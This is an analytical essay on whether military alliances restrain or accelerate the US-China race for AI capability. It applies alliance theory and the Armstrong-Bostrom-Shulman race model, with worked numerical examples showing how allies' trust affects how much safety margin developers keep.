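# Do Military Alliances Restrain or Accelerate the Race for AI Capability?

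## What does the question mean, and what would answer it?

Governments see advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of military and economic strength, and the United States and China are each pushing to develop it partly because they fear what the other will do with it. This competition gives developers and armed forces an incentive to field systems before they finish testing them. The United States has more than thirty allies. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether alliances lead their members to arm less or more, and the disagreement now extends to AI. Allies might ease some of the competitive pressure through mutual restraint and shared standards, or they might add to it.

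### The alliances and the companies

An alliance is a formal agreement between states to support each other militarily under stated conditions. Scholars have often used the word more loosely. In *Alliances*, a survey of the field, Duffield (2012) reviews definitions that cover almost any security cooperation and argues for narrower ones, such as political scientist Glenn Snyder's, in which allies pool their strength against a common enemy. The narrower reading distinguishes alliances from arms control, in which the signatories limit what they can do to one another. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow down AI would be arms control, while one between Washington and Tokyo on how to test military AI would be cooperation within an alliance. The available statistics are based on a broader definition. The largest database lists 648 alliances between 1815 and 2003, including neutrality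 pacts and promises to consult as well as promises to fight.

In the alliances that matter most for AI, the United States is the patron, the stronger state that protects the others, and the others are its junior allies. These include the other 31 members of NATO, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia, which each have their own treaty with Washington. China is the main rival. Carnegie Endowment (2025) assessed seven American alliances and judged that Japan could help the United States in all eight areas of competition with China that it examined, that Australia could help more modestly, and that South Korea was reluctant to use its power against China at all.

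Erika de Wet, a professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity* that none of the Pacific treaties obliges a member to fight for another. Each member promises that if an enemy attacks a partner, it will "act" in line with its own constitutional processes. In law, this is little more than a duty to consult and to consider a response. AUKUS, under which Australia, Britain and the United States share submarine and other military technology, is a partnership without even that promise, although the United States has separate alliances with both of the other members.

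Private companies, rather than any of these governments, own the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and companies develop the leading Chinese models too. This sets AI apart from warships and warheads. Private yards built many battleships, but to a navy's order, so a government that had promised an ally to build fewer could keep its word by cancelling one. An AI company trains its next model for paying customers and to stay ahead of other companies, and would do so even if no state felt threatened. Its home government has to legislate or apply pressure to slow it down, and an allied government can do little beyond setting terms for sales on its own territory. Company ownership also changes what it means to depend on a patron. A ministry that uses a foreign company's model may be renting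 a service that someone abroad can switch off, unlike a navy that has bought a warship and has it in port. That risk became concrete when Washington cut off the strongest American models in 2026.

### Fear of rivals and fear of allies

A capability race is a competition in which each side speeds up its development or military use of AI because it expects the other to do so. Two countries are not in a race just because their companies are both advancing quickly for commercial reasons.

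Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the classic account of how states that want only to be safe can end up racing each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself more secure make others less secure. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten any other state's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right that the fleet was meant for use against Britain, but that they overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

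A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in part, gives an example of this reasoning. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage and Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. On this reasoning, Britain should build its railway whether or not Russia did. The memorandum leaves out the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

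A railway race costs money, but a race in AI can also reduce the competitors' safety margin, meaning the time, testing and limits on use that a developer or armed force accepts even though they slow it down. A state that runs all its tests while its rival skips some may finish second, and how much it will sacrifice to avoid that depends on how bad it thinks second place would be. Americans had this argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while advocates thought that a Soviet bomb first would make catastrophe "all but certain". Jervis describes the opponents' view in terms of a "margin of safety", by which he means security against the rival, not testing. The two are connected because a government that believes it can survive being second can take its time.

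States also fear what their allies might do. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) described an alliance security dilemma, in which a state must decide how firmly to support its ally. If it holds back, it risks abandonment, where the ally fails to give expected support, but if it commits fully, it risks entrapment, where the ally draws it into a conflict or policy it does not want.

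New Zealand is an example of abandonment. Its government refused to let nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered American warships into its ports, and in 1986 the United States suspended its commitments to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 treaty between the two countries and Australia. According to the Lieber Institute article, Washington never gave a legal basis for the suspension. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) uses "abandonment" for both leaving an alliance and withholding support. The second sense matters for AI because a patron can deny its allies a model without breaking any treaty.

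Japan faced a risk of entrapment in the late 1950s. American bases there could have drawn it into a war with the Soviet Union or China, and the security treaty then in force gave Tokyo no way to influence American actions. No such war came, and fear of entrapment is generally much easier to document than entrapment itself. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for a partner that an American commitment had emboldened to behave aggressively. Concern for its reputation and its allies' interests did, however, contribute to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. With AI, entrapment in a policy seems more likely than entrapment in a war. A junior ally might adopt American restrictions on trade with China against its own commercial interest.

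This is a dilemma because reducing one risk tends to raise the other. A state that backs its ally unconditionally is less likely to lose it, but the ally may take more risks. If the state restrains its ally instead, the ally may doubt the alliance and seek security elsewhere. Peh and colleagues argue that both fears weigh more heavily on the junior ally, because a patron can usually refuse to be dragged along.

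### Races inside an alliance and races against a rival

Allies can race against one another as well as against their common rival. A junior ally that doubts its patron may hedge against abandonment by building its own capability or finding other suppliers, and its neighbours may then decide that they cannot be the only ones without such protection. The need for allied forces and their systems to work together, known as interoperability, may also push members to keep up with the fastest among them.

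An alliance can slow one of these races while speeding up the other. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) models states that distrust each other but face the same enemy. In the model, rivalry inside the alliance made members commit more resources to the conflict and reduced free-riding, which is spending less on defence because an ally's forces already protect you. It also made the alliance more likely to win. The model deals with effort in a conflict, and the peacetime development of a technology may not follow the same pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that rivalry inside an alliance must slow it down.

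Keeping allies together can worsen relations with a rival. In the decade before 1914, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were provoking Germany. Snyder observes that Grey could do little about it because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried to conciliate the Germans.

### Three meanings of "racing"

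People who say that an alliance accelerates or restrains the AI race may be talking about how fast the leading bloc advances, how many states build their own systems, or how much of its safety margin each competitor gives up. Suppose that five allies close their national AI programmes and send the money and researchers to one American programme. Fewer states are now building systems, and the bloc as a whole probably advances faster. The safety margin could shrink or grow, depending on whether the programme's managers use the extra staff for testing or for faster development.

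Nuclear weapons provide a case in which an alliance improved one of these quantities and worsened another. The United States has promised to defend its allies, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons. One purpose of this "nuclear umbrella" is to give allies less reason to build their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Trachtenberg (2012), in *US Extended Deterrence*, cites a State Department advisory board that in 2007 called American assurances "the single most important reason many allies have foresworn nuclear weapons". The board based this on diplomatic exchanges, and allied officials who want protection have an interest in stressing its importance, so "single most important" may be too strong. Even so, the view that the umbrella held down the number of nuclear-armed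 states is widely shared.

The same promise gave the patron a reason to build more. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, points out that assuring allies can take more than deterring enemies, because an ally may still feel unsafe when the enemy is already deterred. Anderson (2023) likewise links the credibility of American promises to the size and variety of the country's arsenal, and describes a tension between that arsenal and the restraint Washington urges on others. According to Finabel's *The Military Role of United States Non Strategic Nuclear Weapons in Europe* (2022), the number of American tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, those for use on or near a battlefield, rose from 3,000 in 1960 to 7,000 in 1970. Germany, Italy, Turkey and other members accepted such weapons on their territory as part of burden-sharing, in which allies divide the costs of common defence and bargain over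 each member's share. The Soviet army was also a reason for these weapons, and nobody can say how many of the additional 4,000 the United States would have built without allies to reassure. The alliance appears to have slowed the race if we count nuclear-armed states, but it may well have accelerated it if we count warheads.

### The missing comparison

Judging whether an alliance slowed or sped up a race means comparing what happened with what the same states would have done if they had faced the same threat without the alliance. Researchers can't observe what those states would have done.

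It is hard to tell whether an alliance raised or lowered a state's military spending, because the answer depends on what the state would have spent without it. Suppose a state spends 2 per cent of its national income on defence. A neighbour turns hostile, and the state signs an alliance and raises its spending to 3 per cent. If it would have spent 4 per cent on its own, the alliance saved it one percentage point. If it would have spent 2.5 per cent on its own, and went higher because its new patron insisted, the alliance added half a point. In both cases, the published record would show an alliance followed by higher spending.

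This ambiguity appears in real data because threats lead states both to form alliances and to arm. Kenneth Waltz, whose work Duffield summarises, divided the means by which states pursue their ends into internal efforts, such as building up their own forces, and external ones, such as strengthening an alliance. Stephen Walt argued that states ally against threats, and that a threat depends on another state's power, nearness, offensive forces and apparent intentions. A threatened state is therefore likely to arm and look for allies at the same time, so a simple comparison of allied and unallied states will make alliances appear to cause arming even if every alliance restrained its members. The comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction. States turn to allies when arming alone would cost too much, so low spending among allied states may reflect limited resources rather than any effect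 of the alliance.

The threat also changes in response to the alliance. Germany reacted to the ties between Britain, France and Russia, so those ties caused part of the danger the three countries later faced. A study that holds the threat constant will miss this effect. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how much of the rival's build-up would have happened without the alliance.

Evidence is most useful where the alliance changed and the threat did not. New Zealand lost its American guarantee over port visits, not because any enemy had grown stronger or weaker. The American defence strategy of 2026 may provide a larger test. Under it, allies are to "take primary responsibility" for their own defence with "more limited" American support, according to the Congressional Research Service. If allies now start AI projects that they had previously left to the United States, the alliance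 had probably been holding those projects back. But Washington is also urging its allies to do more, and the effect of that urging will be hard to separate from the effect of reduced support.

Restraint means that one ally causes another to forgo, delay or limit a weapon or action it would otherwise have chosen. Proving restraint requires evidence of what the second ally would otherwise have done. Government records can help here where statistics cannot, because they may include a plan, a budget line or a minister's note from before the first ally objected. For AI, some of the evidence would have to come from companies. A postponed release or an added round of tests counts as restraint by an ally only if the company would have gone ahead without the ally's objection, and companies postpone releases for many other reasons.

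## How could an alliance slow a race, and how could it speed one up?

The simplest way an alliance could slow a race is by letting a state rely on its ally's forces and build less itself. But allies also make demands, have enemies of their own and sometimes fail to come to a state's defence, and each of these can push the state to build more.

### Letting an ally do the arming

Morrow (1993), in *Arms versus allies*, treats weapons and alliances as two ways of gaining security. Weapons take money away from other uses, while an alliance requires a government to give up aims that conflict with its ally's. Either choice will anger somebody at home, and a government under threat weighs that opposition against the protection it gets. An alliance slows arming when it provides security with less domestic opposition than weapons would. Austria and France both had reason to fear Prussia in the 1860s,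 and the standard theories imply that they should have joined forces. Morrow argues that they armed separately because that was politically easier for each government. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

Once an alliance exists, its members may leave most of the arming to the largest of them. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explained that this can happen because deterrence is largely a public good among allies. A force that deters an attack on one member can usually deter attacks on the others at little extra cost, and it is hard to exclude a member that did not pay. Each government weighs the full cost of another division against its own share of the benefit and ignores the benefit to its allies. The alliance therefore buys less defence than its members would choose jointly, and the member that values defence most pays more than its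 share. Olson and Zeckhauser found that, among fourteen NATO members in 1964, the larger economies tended to spend a larger part of their income on defence.

### Two allies and one defence

Olson and Zeckhauser imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. A few invented numbers show how their argument works. Suppose a patron values a total defence of Q units at 10 ln Q, its junior ally values it at 4 ln Q, and each unit costs 1. The logarithm (ln) makes each further unit worth less than the one before, so at a total of Q, one more is worth about 10/Q to the patron and 4/Q to the junior ally. A state stops buying when the next unit is worth no more than it costs, so on its own the patron buys 10 units and the junior ally buys 4.

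Suppose they now form an alliance in which each counts the other's forces as its own but they don't coordinate. With the patron's 10 units in place, another unit is worth only 0.4 to the junior ally and still costs 1, so the junior ally buys none. If it kept its 4 units for a while, the patron would cut back to 6, but the junior ally would still have more defence than it wanted to pay for and would start cutting too. They settle only when the patron has 10 units and the junior ally has none.

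If the two allies planned jointly, they would add their valuations together. At a total of 10, one more unit is worth 1 to the patron and 0.4 to the junior ally. That is 1.4 in total for a cost of 1, so they should keep buying until they have 14. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies would want the joint optimum if they split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to what it is worth to each. Here the patron would pay about 71 per cent and the junior ally about 29 per cent, and at those prices each would want exactly 14.

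The alliance in this example reduces arming because its members fail to cooperate. When they cooperate well, they have 40 per cent more arms. That total matches what the two would have bought without an alliance only because the example uses logarithmic valuations. But in Olson and Zeckhauser's general model, allies who place some value on having more defence also buy less when they decide separately than when they plan together.

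So far the junior ally has trusted its patron completely. Suppose instead that it has some doubt p, from 0 (complete trust) to 1 (no trust), while the patron stays at 10 units. The junior ally then counts on only 10(1 − p) units from the patron and buys enough to cover any shortfall below the 4 it wants, which is max(0, 4 − 10(1 − p)). It starts to arm only when p passes 0.6.

The discount is a simplification. It treats a doubtful patron as one that will certainly send part of its forces, when the real worry is often that it will send none. Suppose instead that p is the probability that nothing arrives. The junior ally then chooses its own purchase q to maximise 4(1 − p) ln(10 + q) + 4p ln q − q, and the answer is √(9 + 40p) − 3. The two kinds of doubt lead to very different purchases:

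| Doubt (p) | Units bought if the ally discounts the patron's forces | Units bought if the ally fears that none will arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |

An ally that fears getting nothing from its patron starts to arm at the slightest doubt, because the logarithm makes having no defence infinitely bad. Real governments are less extreme, but they do insure against unlikely disasters. The result also depends on holding the patron's forces at 10. If the patron trusted its ally's new forces, it would cut one unit of its own for every unit the ally added, and the total would stay at 10.

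In *Do Allies Really Free Ride?*, Lanoszka (2015) doubts that states trust each other enough for free-riding to be their first choice. A patron can decline to defend a particular ally, so its protection is not really a public good. Weak states also have the most to lose from relying on it, because the patron may strike a deal with the enemy at their expense, as Taiwan learned. Lanoszka thinks low spending usually has other causes. The ally may not feel very threatened, or it may have given up nuclear weapons in exchange for protection. Trust probably also varies with the patron. In *Arms versus Democratic Allies*, Digiuseppe and Poast (2016) argue that only states with democratic allies can safely cut their own arms, because democracies are more likely to keep their promises.

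Olson and Zeckhauser recognised two situations in which allies would not leave defence to the largest member. One is extreme danger, when a government will put any help it receives into more defence. American mobilisation greatly increased the forces on Britain's side between 1941 and 1944, but Britain did not reduce its war effort. The other is when a country's forces also bring it benefits that its allies do not share. Portugal raised troops to fight the independence movement in Angola, and allies who distrust each other may arm in case they later quarrel. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded, oddly, that an alliance can have larger forces when its members get on badly, which fits Niou and Zeigler's later finding that rivalry inside an alliance reduces free-riding.

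### Holding a partner back

Allies also slow each other down by objecting. In the 1970s, the historian Paul Schroeder, whom Peh and colleagues cite, described alliances as tools for managing a partner. Pressman (2002), in *Leashes or lemmings?*, tested the idea on three disagreements between Britain and the United States about using force: Iran in 1951, Indochina in 1954 and Suez in 1956. He concluded that restraint sometimes works, depending on the allies' capabilities, their interests and what they communicate to each other. Shared norms and domestic opinion explained the outcomes less well. He also found that some states form an alliance expressly to restrain their new ally. Pressman (2012), in *Warring Friends*, covers a century of alliances in Europe and Asia and, according to a review by the political scientist John Ikenberry, finds this motive as important as mutual protection.

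Weaker allies can also restrain stronger ones. Peh and colleagues describe three ways a junior ally can do this. It can say in alliance meetings what it will not support, recruit other countries to make escalation more politically damaging, or offer the adversary inducements to negotiate. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed the United States to make the Chinese Nationalists withdraw from disputed islands near the mainland. Peh and colleagues leave out the threat to quit the alliance, because a state that depends heavily on its patron can hardly ever use it.

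The stronger ally can also lose leverage if it depends on the weaker one. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) discusses alliances in which each member needs the others to survive. (This is Jack Snyder, not the Glenn Snyder who described the alliance security dilemma.) If a reckless ally's defeat would badly weaken your own security, you cannot restrain it by threatening to stay out of its war. Restraint therefore requires some inequality between allies, or at least something that one wants and the other can withhold. Most of these episodes also concern the use of force, and a government may find it easier to drop a plan for an attack than to close a laboratory it has funded for years.

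### Agreeing on a standard

An armed force that skips a three-month test can field its system three months early. If its allies all do the same, none gains on the others and they all have less reliable systems. A common standard could remove the temptation. If every ally refuses to buy or connect to a system that has not passed an agreed test, a supplier that skips the test loses its customers. Such a standard gives allies a way to hold back together, a possibility that the British railway memorandum of 1903 left out.

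This works only if the allies can tell whether a system passed, and if the supplier loses more from exclusion than it gains from the extra three months. But the main rival, China, has not signed, so the standard may end a race among the allies while leaving each of them as afraid as before that China will get there first. Olson and Zeckhauser's reasoning applies here too. All the members benefit when one of them waits, but the one that waits bears the loss, so each would like the others to be the careful ones. The standard they can all accept may be one that the least patient member would have met anyway.

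### Demanding more from allies

Olson and Zeckhauser thought a patron could do little about low spending by its allies, because signing the treaty takes away its best threat, to leave an ally undefended, and carrying out that threat would only strengthen the common enemy. *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (Blankenship 2023) examines a more mixed record, in which the United States pressed some allies successfully, failed with others and sometimes did not try. *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing* (Blankenship 2024) recounts how Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon frequently threatened to abandon West Germany and South Korea to get them to increase their defence efforts.

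The disagreement comes down to whether the ally believes its patron's threat to withdraw protection. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* lists circumstances that make the threat believable, such as a patron short of money, voters who want fewer commitments abroad, or a treaty that promises little. The ally must also need protection badly. West Germany became one of NATO's highest spenders even though the roughly 250,000 American troops on its soil should have reassured it. In the 1970s Washington had much more success in pressing South Korea to spend more than in pressing Japan, although Japan hosted as many American troops and had an economy 25 times as large. West Germany and South Korea each shared a land border with a likely invader, while the sea protected Japan. A paper for the think tank Defense Priorities points out that geography can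 also lead allies to disagree about whether an adversary poses a serious threat. That disagreement makes them harder to pressure.

But a patron may not want its allies to do much more. Blankenship describes American protection as one side of an exchange. In return, Washington gets military bases, help with sanctions and support for its foreign policy, and an ally that can defend itself has less reason to supply them. France, which had one of the strongest armies in Europe and its own nuclear weapons, left NATO's military command and converted large dollar reserves into gold. American officials have called for a more self-reliant Europe since the 1950s but have repeatedly hesitated when Europeans proposed something specific. In 2019, the Trump administration objected to rules that would limit American firms' part in European defence projects and threatened to restrict European firms' access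 to the American market.

Blankenship expects pressure to work best, and to carry the least risk for Washington, when it is applied to medium-sized allies close to the enemy. The allies that could contribute most are also the most able to act independently.

### Fear of abandonment can push either way

A patron can threaten to abandon an ally either to make it arm or to stop it from arming. *The Shadow of Exit from NATO* (Schuessler and Shifrinson, 2019) describes the United States doing both. In December 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned the Europeans that Washington would have to make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy if they failed to create the European Defence Community, a plan to merge the forces of France, West Germany and some of their neighbours so that American troops could eventually go home. In early 1963 President Kennedy made it clear to the West Germans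 that they could not count on American protection if they followed France towards an independent European policy, particularly on nuclear weapons.

The first threat failed in its immediate aim. The French legislature rejected the Defence Community in August 1954, and the Americans stayed. But the warning worried the British enough that they made a long-term commitment to defend the continent, and West Germany joined NATO instead. In 1963 the West Germans gave way and added a preamble to their new treaty with France that affirmed their loyalty to NATO. In the 1970s, Washington pressed South Korea to build up its conventional forces while blocking its nuclear weapons programme. To predict whether an ally that fears abandonment will arm more or less, we therefore also need to know what its patron is asking for.

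These threats work only if the ally believes the patron may leave if the ally refuses but will stay if it agrees. Blankenship therefore advises American officials to combine threats with assurances. An ally that stops believing the assurances gains nothing by obeying and has a strong reason to hedge. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy all looked into nuclear weapons in the 1950s, which Lanoszka attributes partly to doubts about American guarantees.

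Junior allies may also spend more to prove their loyalty, even without any threat. This spending need not go to new weapons. Peh and colleagues recount that in the 1991 Gulf War, Japan contributed money instead of combat troops because its government feared entrapment.

### Taking on an ally's quarrels

Christensen and Snyder wanted to know why the European powers made opposite mistakes before the two world wars. They call the mistake of 1914 chain-ganging, in which each state follows its ally into war because it cannot survive the ally's defeat. When Austria-Hungary went to war, Germany had to follow or be left alone in the middle of Europe. The mistake of the 1930s was buck-passing, in which each state leaves the job of stopping an aggressor to somebody else. After Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's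 chance to take the lead.

Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to what leaders believed about military technology. Before 1914, most leaders thought attackers had the advantage. They expected a quick, cheap war in which an ally left alone might collapse within weeks, so they thought they had no time to wait. By the late 1930s, leaders expected defenders to hold out in a long and expensive war, so letting an ally fight first looked safe and saved money. Both beliefs proved wrong. Christensen and Snyder limit the argument to a world of several comparable powers. When two superpowers dominate, neither depends on its small allies for survival, and no small ally can take on the other superpower alone, so rushing into an ally's war and leaving an ally to fight first should both be less common.

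The theory is about how states enter wars, so applying it to peacetime arming is an inference. A state that expects to fight in its ally's war has to prepare for that war as well as its own, and will probably want larger forces sooner. If it expects someone else to fight first, it can put off the spending. Morrow's case of Austria and France is a problem for the theory, which implies that they should have allied against Prussia in the 1860s, when they did not. Morrow also doubts that anyone can classify a technology as favouring attack or defence, since the same weapon may help an army against one opponent and be of little use against another.

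An alliance can also cause the rival to arm. In the example of the two allies with 10 and 4 units, a rival that has a quarrel only with the smaller one faced 4 units before the alliance and faces 10 afterwards, even though the allies now own fewer weapons between them. It may build more in reply, and the allies may respond in turn. Lanoszka thinks that Soviet countermeasures would probably have cancelled out any large conventional build-up by Western Europe during the Cold War. An alliance can speed up a rival's arming only if the rival was not already arming as fast as it could.

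### If entrapment is rare, does it matter?

Beckley (2015) examined several decades of American conflicts in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* and found that alliances had drawn the United States into far fewer of them than many observers assume. He thinks Americans should blame their unwise wars on decisions made at home. Peh and colleagues report that political scientist Tongfi Kim thinks patrons worry more about entrapment than about abandonment only because they worry so little about abandonment.

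Entrapment may be rare partly because patrons choose their allies carefully. *To Arm or to Ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) argues that great powers offer alliances only to states whose interests closely match their own. If so, the states most likely to cause trouble never got a treaty, and the low count of entrapments is weak evidence of what would happen if they did.

The more important limit is that Beckley counted American conflicts. His finding gives good reason to doubt that a junior ally could drag Washington into a war, and probably into an AI policy that Washington disliked. It does not measure how often junior allies adopt a patron's policies against their own interests, since those cases would not appear in a list of wars. Fear of entrapment can also affect what a government buys, even if entrapment never happens.

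### What to expect with AI

If allies' capabilities can substitute for one another, junior allies would probably rent American models and keep their national projects small. This effect is likely to be weaker than it was for nuclear deterrence. A national AI model also serves a country's own companies and hospitals, and in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, private benefits of this kind keep allies spending. A patron can also cut one ally off from a model much more easily than from deterrence, and access to a model is closer to all or nothing than a promise of troops is. Allies would therefore probably act more like a state that fears it will get no help at all, and start small national programmes long before they lose faith in the United States.

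Better coordination should make the bloc faster, because allies that jointly plan how to use their chips, data and engineers will probably build more capable systems than allies that each leave the effort to someone else. Safety testing fits the theory of free-riding better than model-building does, because a report on how a model fails is useful to every ally and easy to share. Allies will tend to do too little testing collectively, and the government most worried about failures will do most of it, whether or not it is the patron.

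If allies restrain each other, government records should show systems that one ally delayed or dropped after another objected. An objecting ally's influence will depend on what it can withhold, so a state that supplies equipment American developers cannot get elsewhere will have more influence than one that only buys their products. If common standards work, companies should change or delay systems across the whole alliance. A company that instead launches first in the country with the weakest rules still benefits from cutting corners.

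American demands should raise spending on military AI most in exposed, medium-sized allies such as South Korea and Poland. Washington will probably ask France and Germany for more capability while resisting European systems that could replace American ones.

The United States and China are far enough ahead in AI that Christensen and Snyder's reasoning about two superpowers seems to apply. Washington is therefore unlikely to feel bound by any junior ally's policy, although junior allies may feel bound by Washington's. Washington could have less freedom if governments come to believe that AI gives a decisive advantage to whoever attacks first, because they would then have less time to see whether an ally can cope alone. China will probably speed up its AI development after visible steps by the alliance, such as a joint programme or shared export controls, and by more than its companies' commercial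 plans would explain.

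## What do models of a risky technology race say about allies?

In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, allies choose how much defence to buy but not how carefully to build it. This omission matters little for battleships, because a badly tested one mostly endangers its own crew. But an accident with advanced AI could harm every country, and a competitor might still risk one to finish first. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have modelled this temptation. Most of their models have two competitors, or several that are all equally hostile, but the best-known one can include an ally with only a small change.

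### Skill, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.4 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. The winning team's AI then has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

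A safe victory is worth 1 to the team that wins it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks another team's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can also be high because the technology is so powerful that losing would badly damage a state's security, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Even a close ally might have this kind of enmity, since it need not involve hatred.

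In the simplest version, teams know only that each team's capability, including their own, lies between 0 and a maximum, µ. If one of n teams lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, where e is the enmity between teams. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its chance of causing a disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With µ and e both at 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2. Halving the enmity raises those levels to 1 and 0.4.

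Less enmity between teams makes the race safer in every version of the model, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Weak teams then take the largest risks, but they are less likely to win against many competitors, so adding teams can reduce the danger.

Information about capabilities tends to increase the danger. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own, about 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if both know both. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, sharing technology and building trust.

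*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also presents a case for merging. It models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most mental work. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed and less to safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous. The effect on safety would therefore be harder to predict for a merger of allied programmes that also attracted new money than for one that only combined existing teams.

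### How the runner-up limits the leader

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the runner-up trails the leader by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by setting its own slightly below s − Δ. Its expected gain from winning equals its own safety level, or about s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore does better by undercutting the leader when s > Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it, which is s = min(1, Δ/e).

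Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and Emery-Xu and colleagues derive it as a limiting case of their more general model. The formula includes how much the team behind would mind losing, but not the leader's own enmity. A patron's safety margin can therefore depend on how much its allies trust it, even if it trusts them completely.

### Adding an ally

Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams but do not work out what would follow. The new calculations below do so, building on the published formula and using invented numbers.

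The leader has a capability of 1.0. Its ally has a capability of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.2, and their common rival has a capability of 0.6 and an enmity of 1. Each would undercut any safety level above its capability gap with the leader divided by its enmity. That limit is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, for the ally and 0.4/1, or 0.4, for the rival. The leader has to stay within both limits, so it chooses 0.4.

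| Situation | Ally's limit | Rival's limit | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally trusts the leader (enmity 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Ally loses trust (enmity 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Allies pool their work and reach 1.1 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Rival then catches up to 0.9 | none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |

When the ally's enmity is below 0.25, the rival sets the lower limit and the ally makes no difference. Reassuring an ally that is already fairly trusting does not raise the leader's safety here, but losing the ally's trust can halve it. An ally that fears abandonment could therefore make the leader less careful, even though neither country wants to harm the other.

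Strengthening an ally without merging the programmes can also backfire. If burden-sharing raises the ally's capability to 0.95 while its enmity stays at 0.2, the ally's limit falls to 0.25, and the leader's safety falls with it.

Pooling stops the ally from competing and lengthens the lead over the rival. Proposals for a joint allied AI project count on both benefits, but the rival can undo the second. The pooled team gains 0.1 over the original leader, and if the rival also gains 0.1, safety returns to 0.4. A merger that makes the rival more hostile may also leave safety unchanged, even if the rival builds no faster. For example, if the rival's enmity was 0.8 before the merger, the leader could already choose a safety level of 0.5. If the merger then raised the rival's enmity to 1, safety would stay at 0.5. Without a merger, diplomacy that lowered the rival's enmity from 1 to 0.8 would raise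 safety from 0.4 to 0.5, as much as pooling does.

### When a lead only improves the odds

In these examples, the state with the higher score always wins, whether it leads by 0.01 or 0.5. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a better score raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They use the term "decisiveness" for how strongly a small lead affects the odds. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In an indecisive race, luck matters so much that cutting corners on safety gains little, so states are careful.

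States that know each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but cut their precautions sharply if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. They give the example of the late 1950s, when American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to catch up. The officials learned the truth in 1961, when the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model loosely, since it concerns how many missiles the Americans built more than how safely they built them. Still, it suggests that allies who share accurate intelligence about a rival could slow a race by correcting an exaggerated fear, although the same intelligence could speed up a race that really was close.

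Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then free-rides on the other's precautions and takes fewer of its own. This problem could arise in an alliance with several national AI programmes, but not in one with a single programme.

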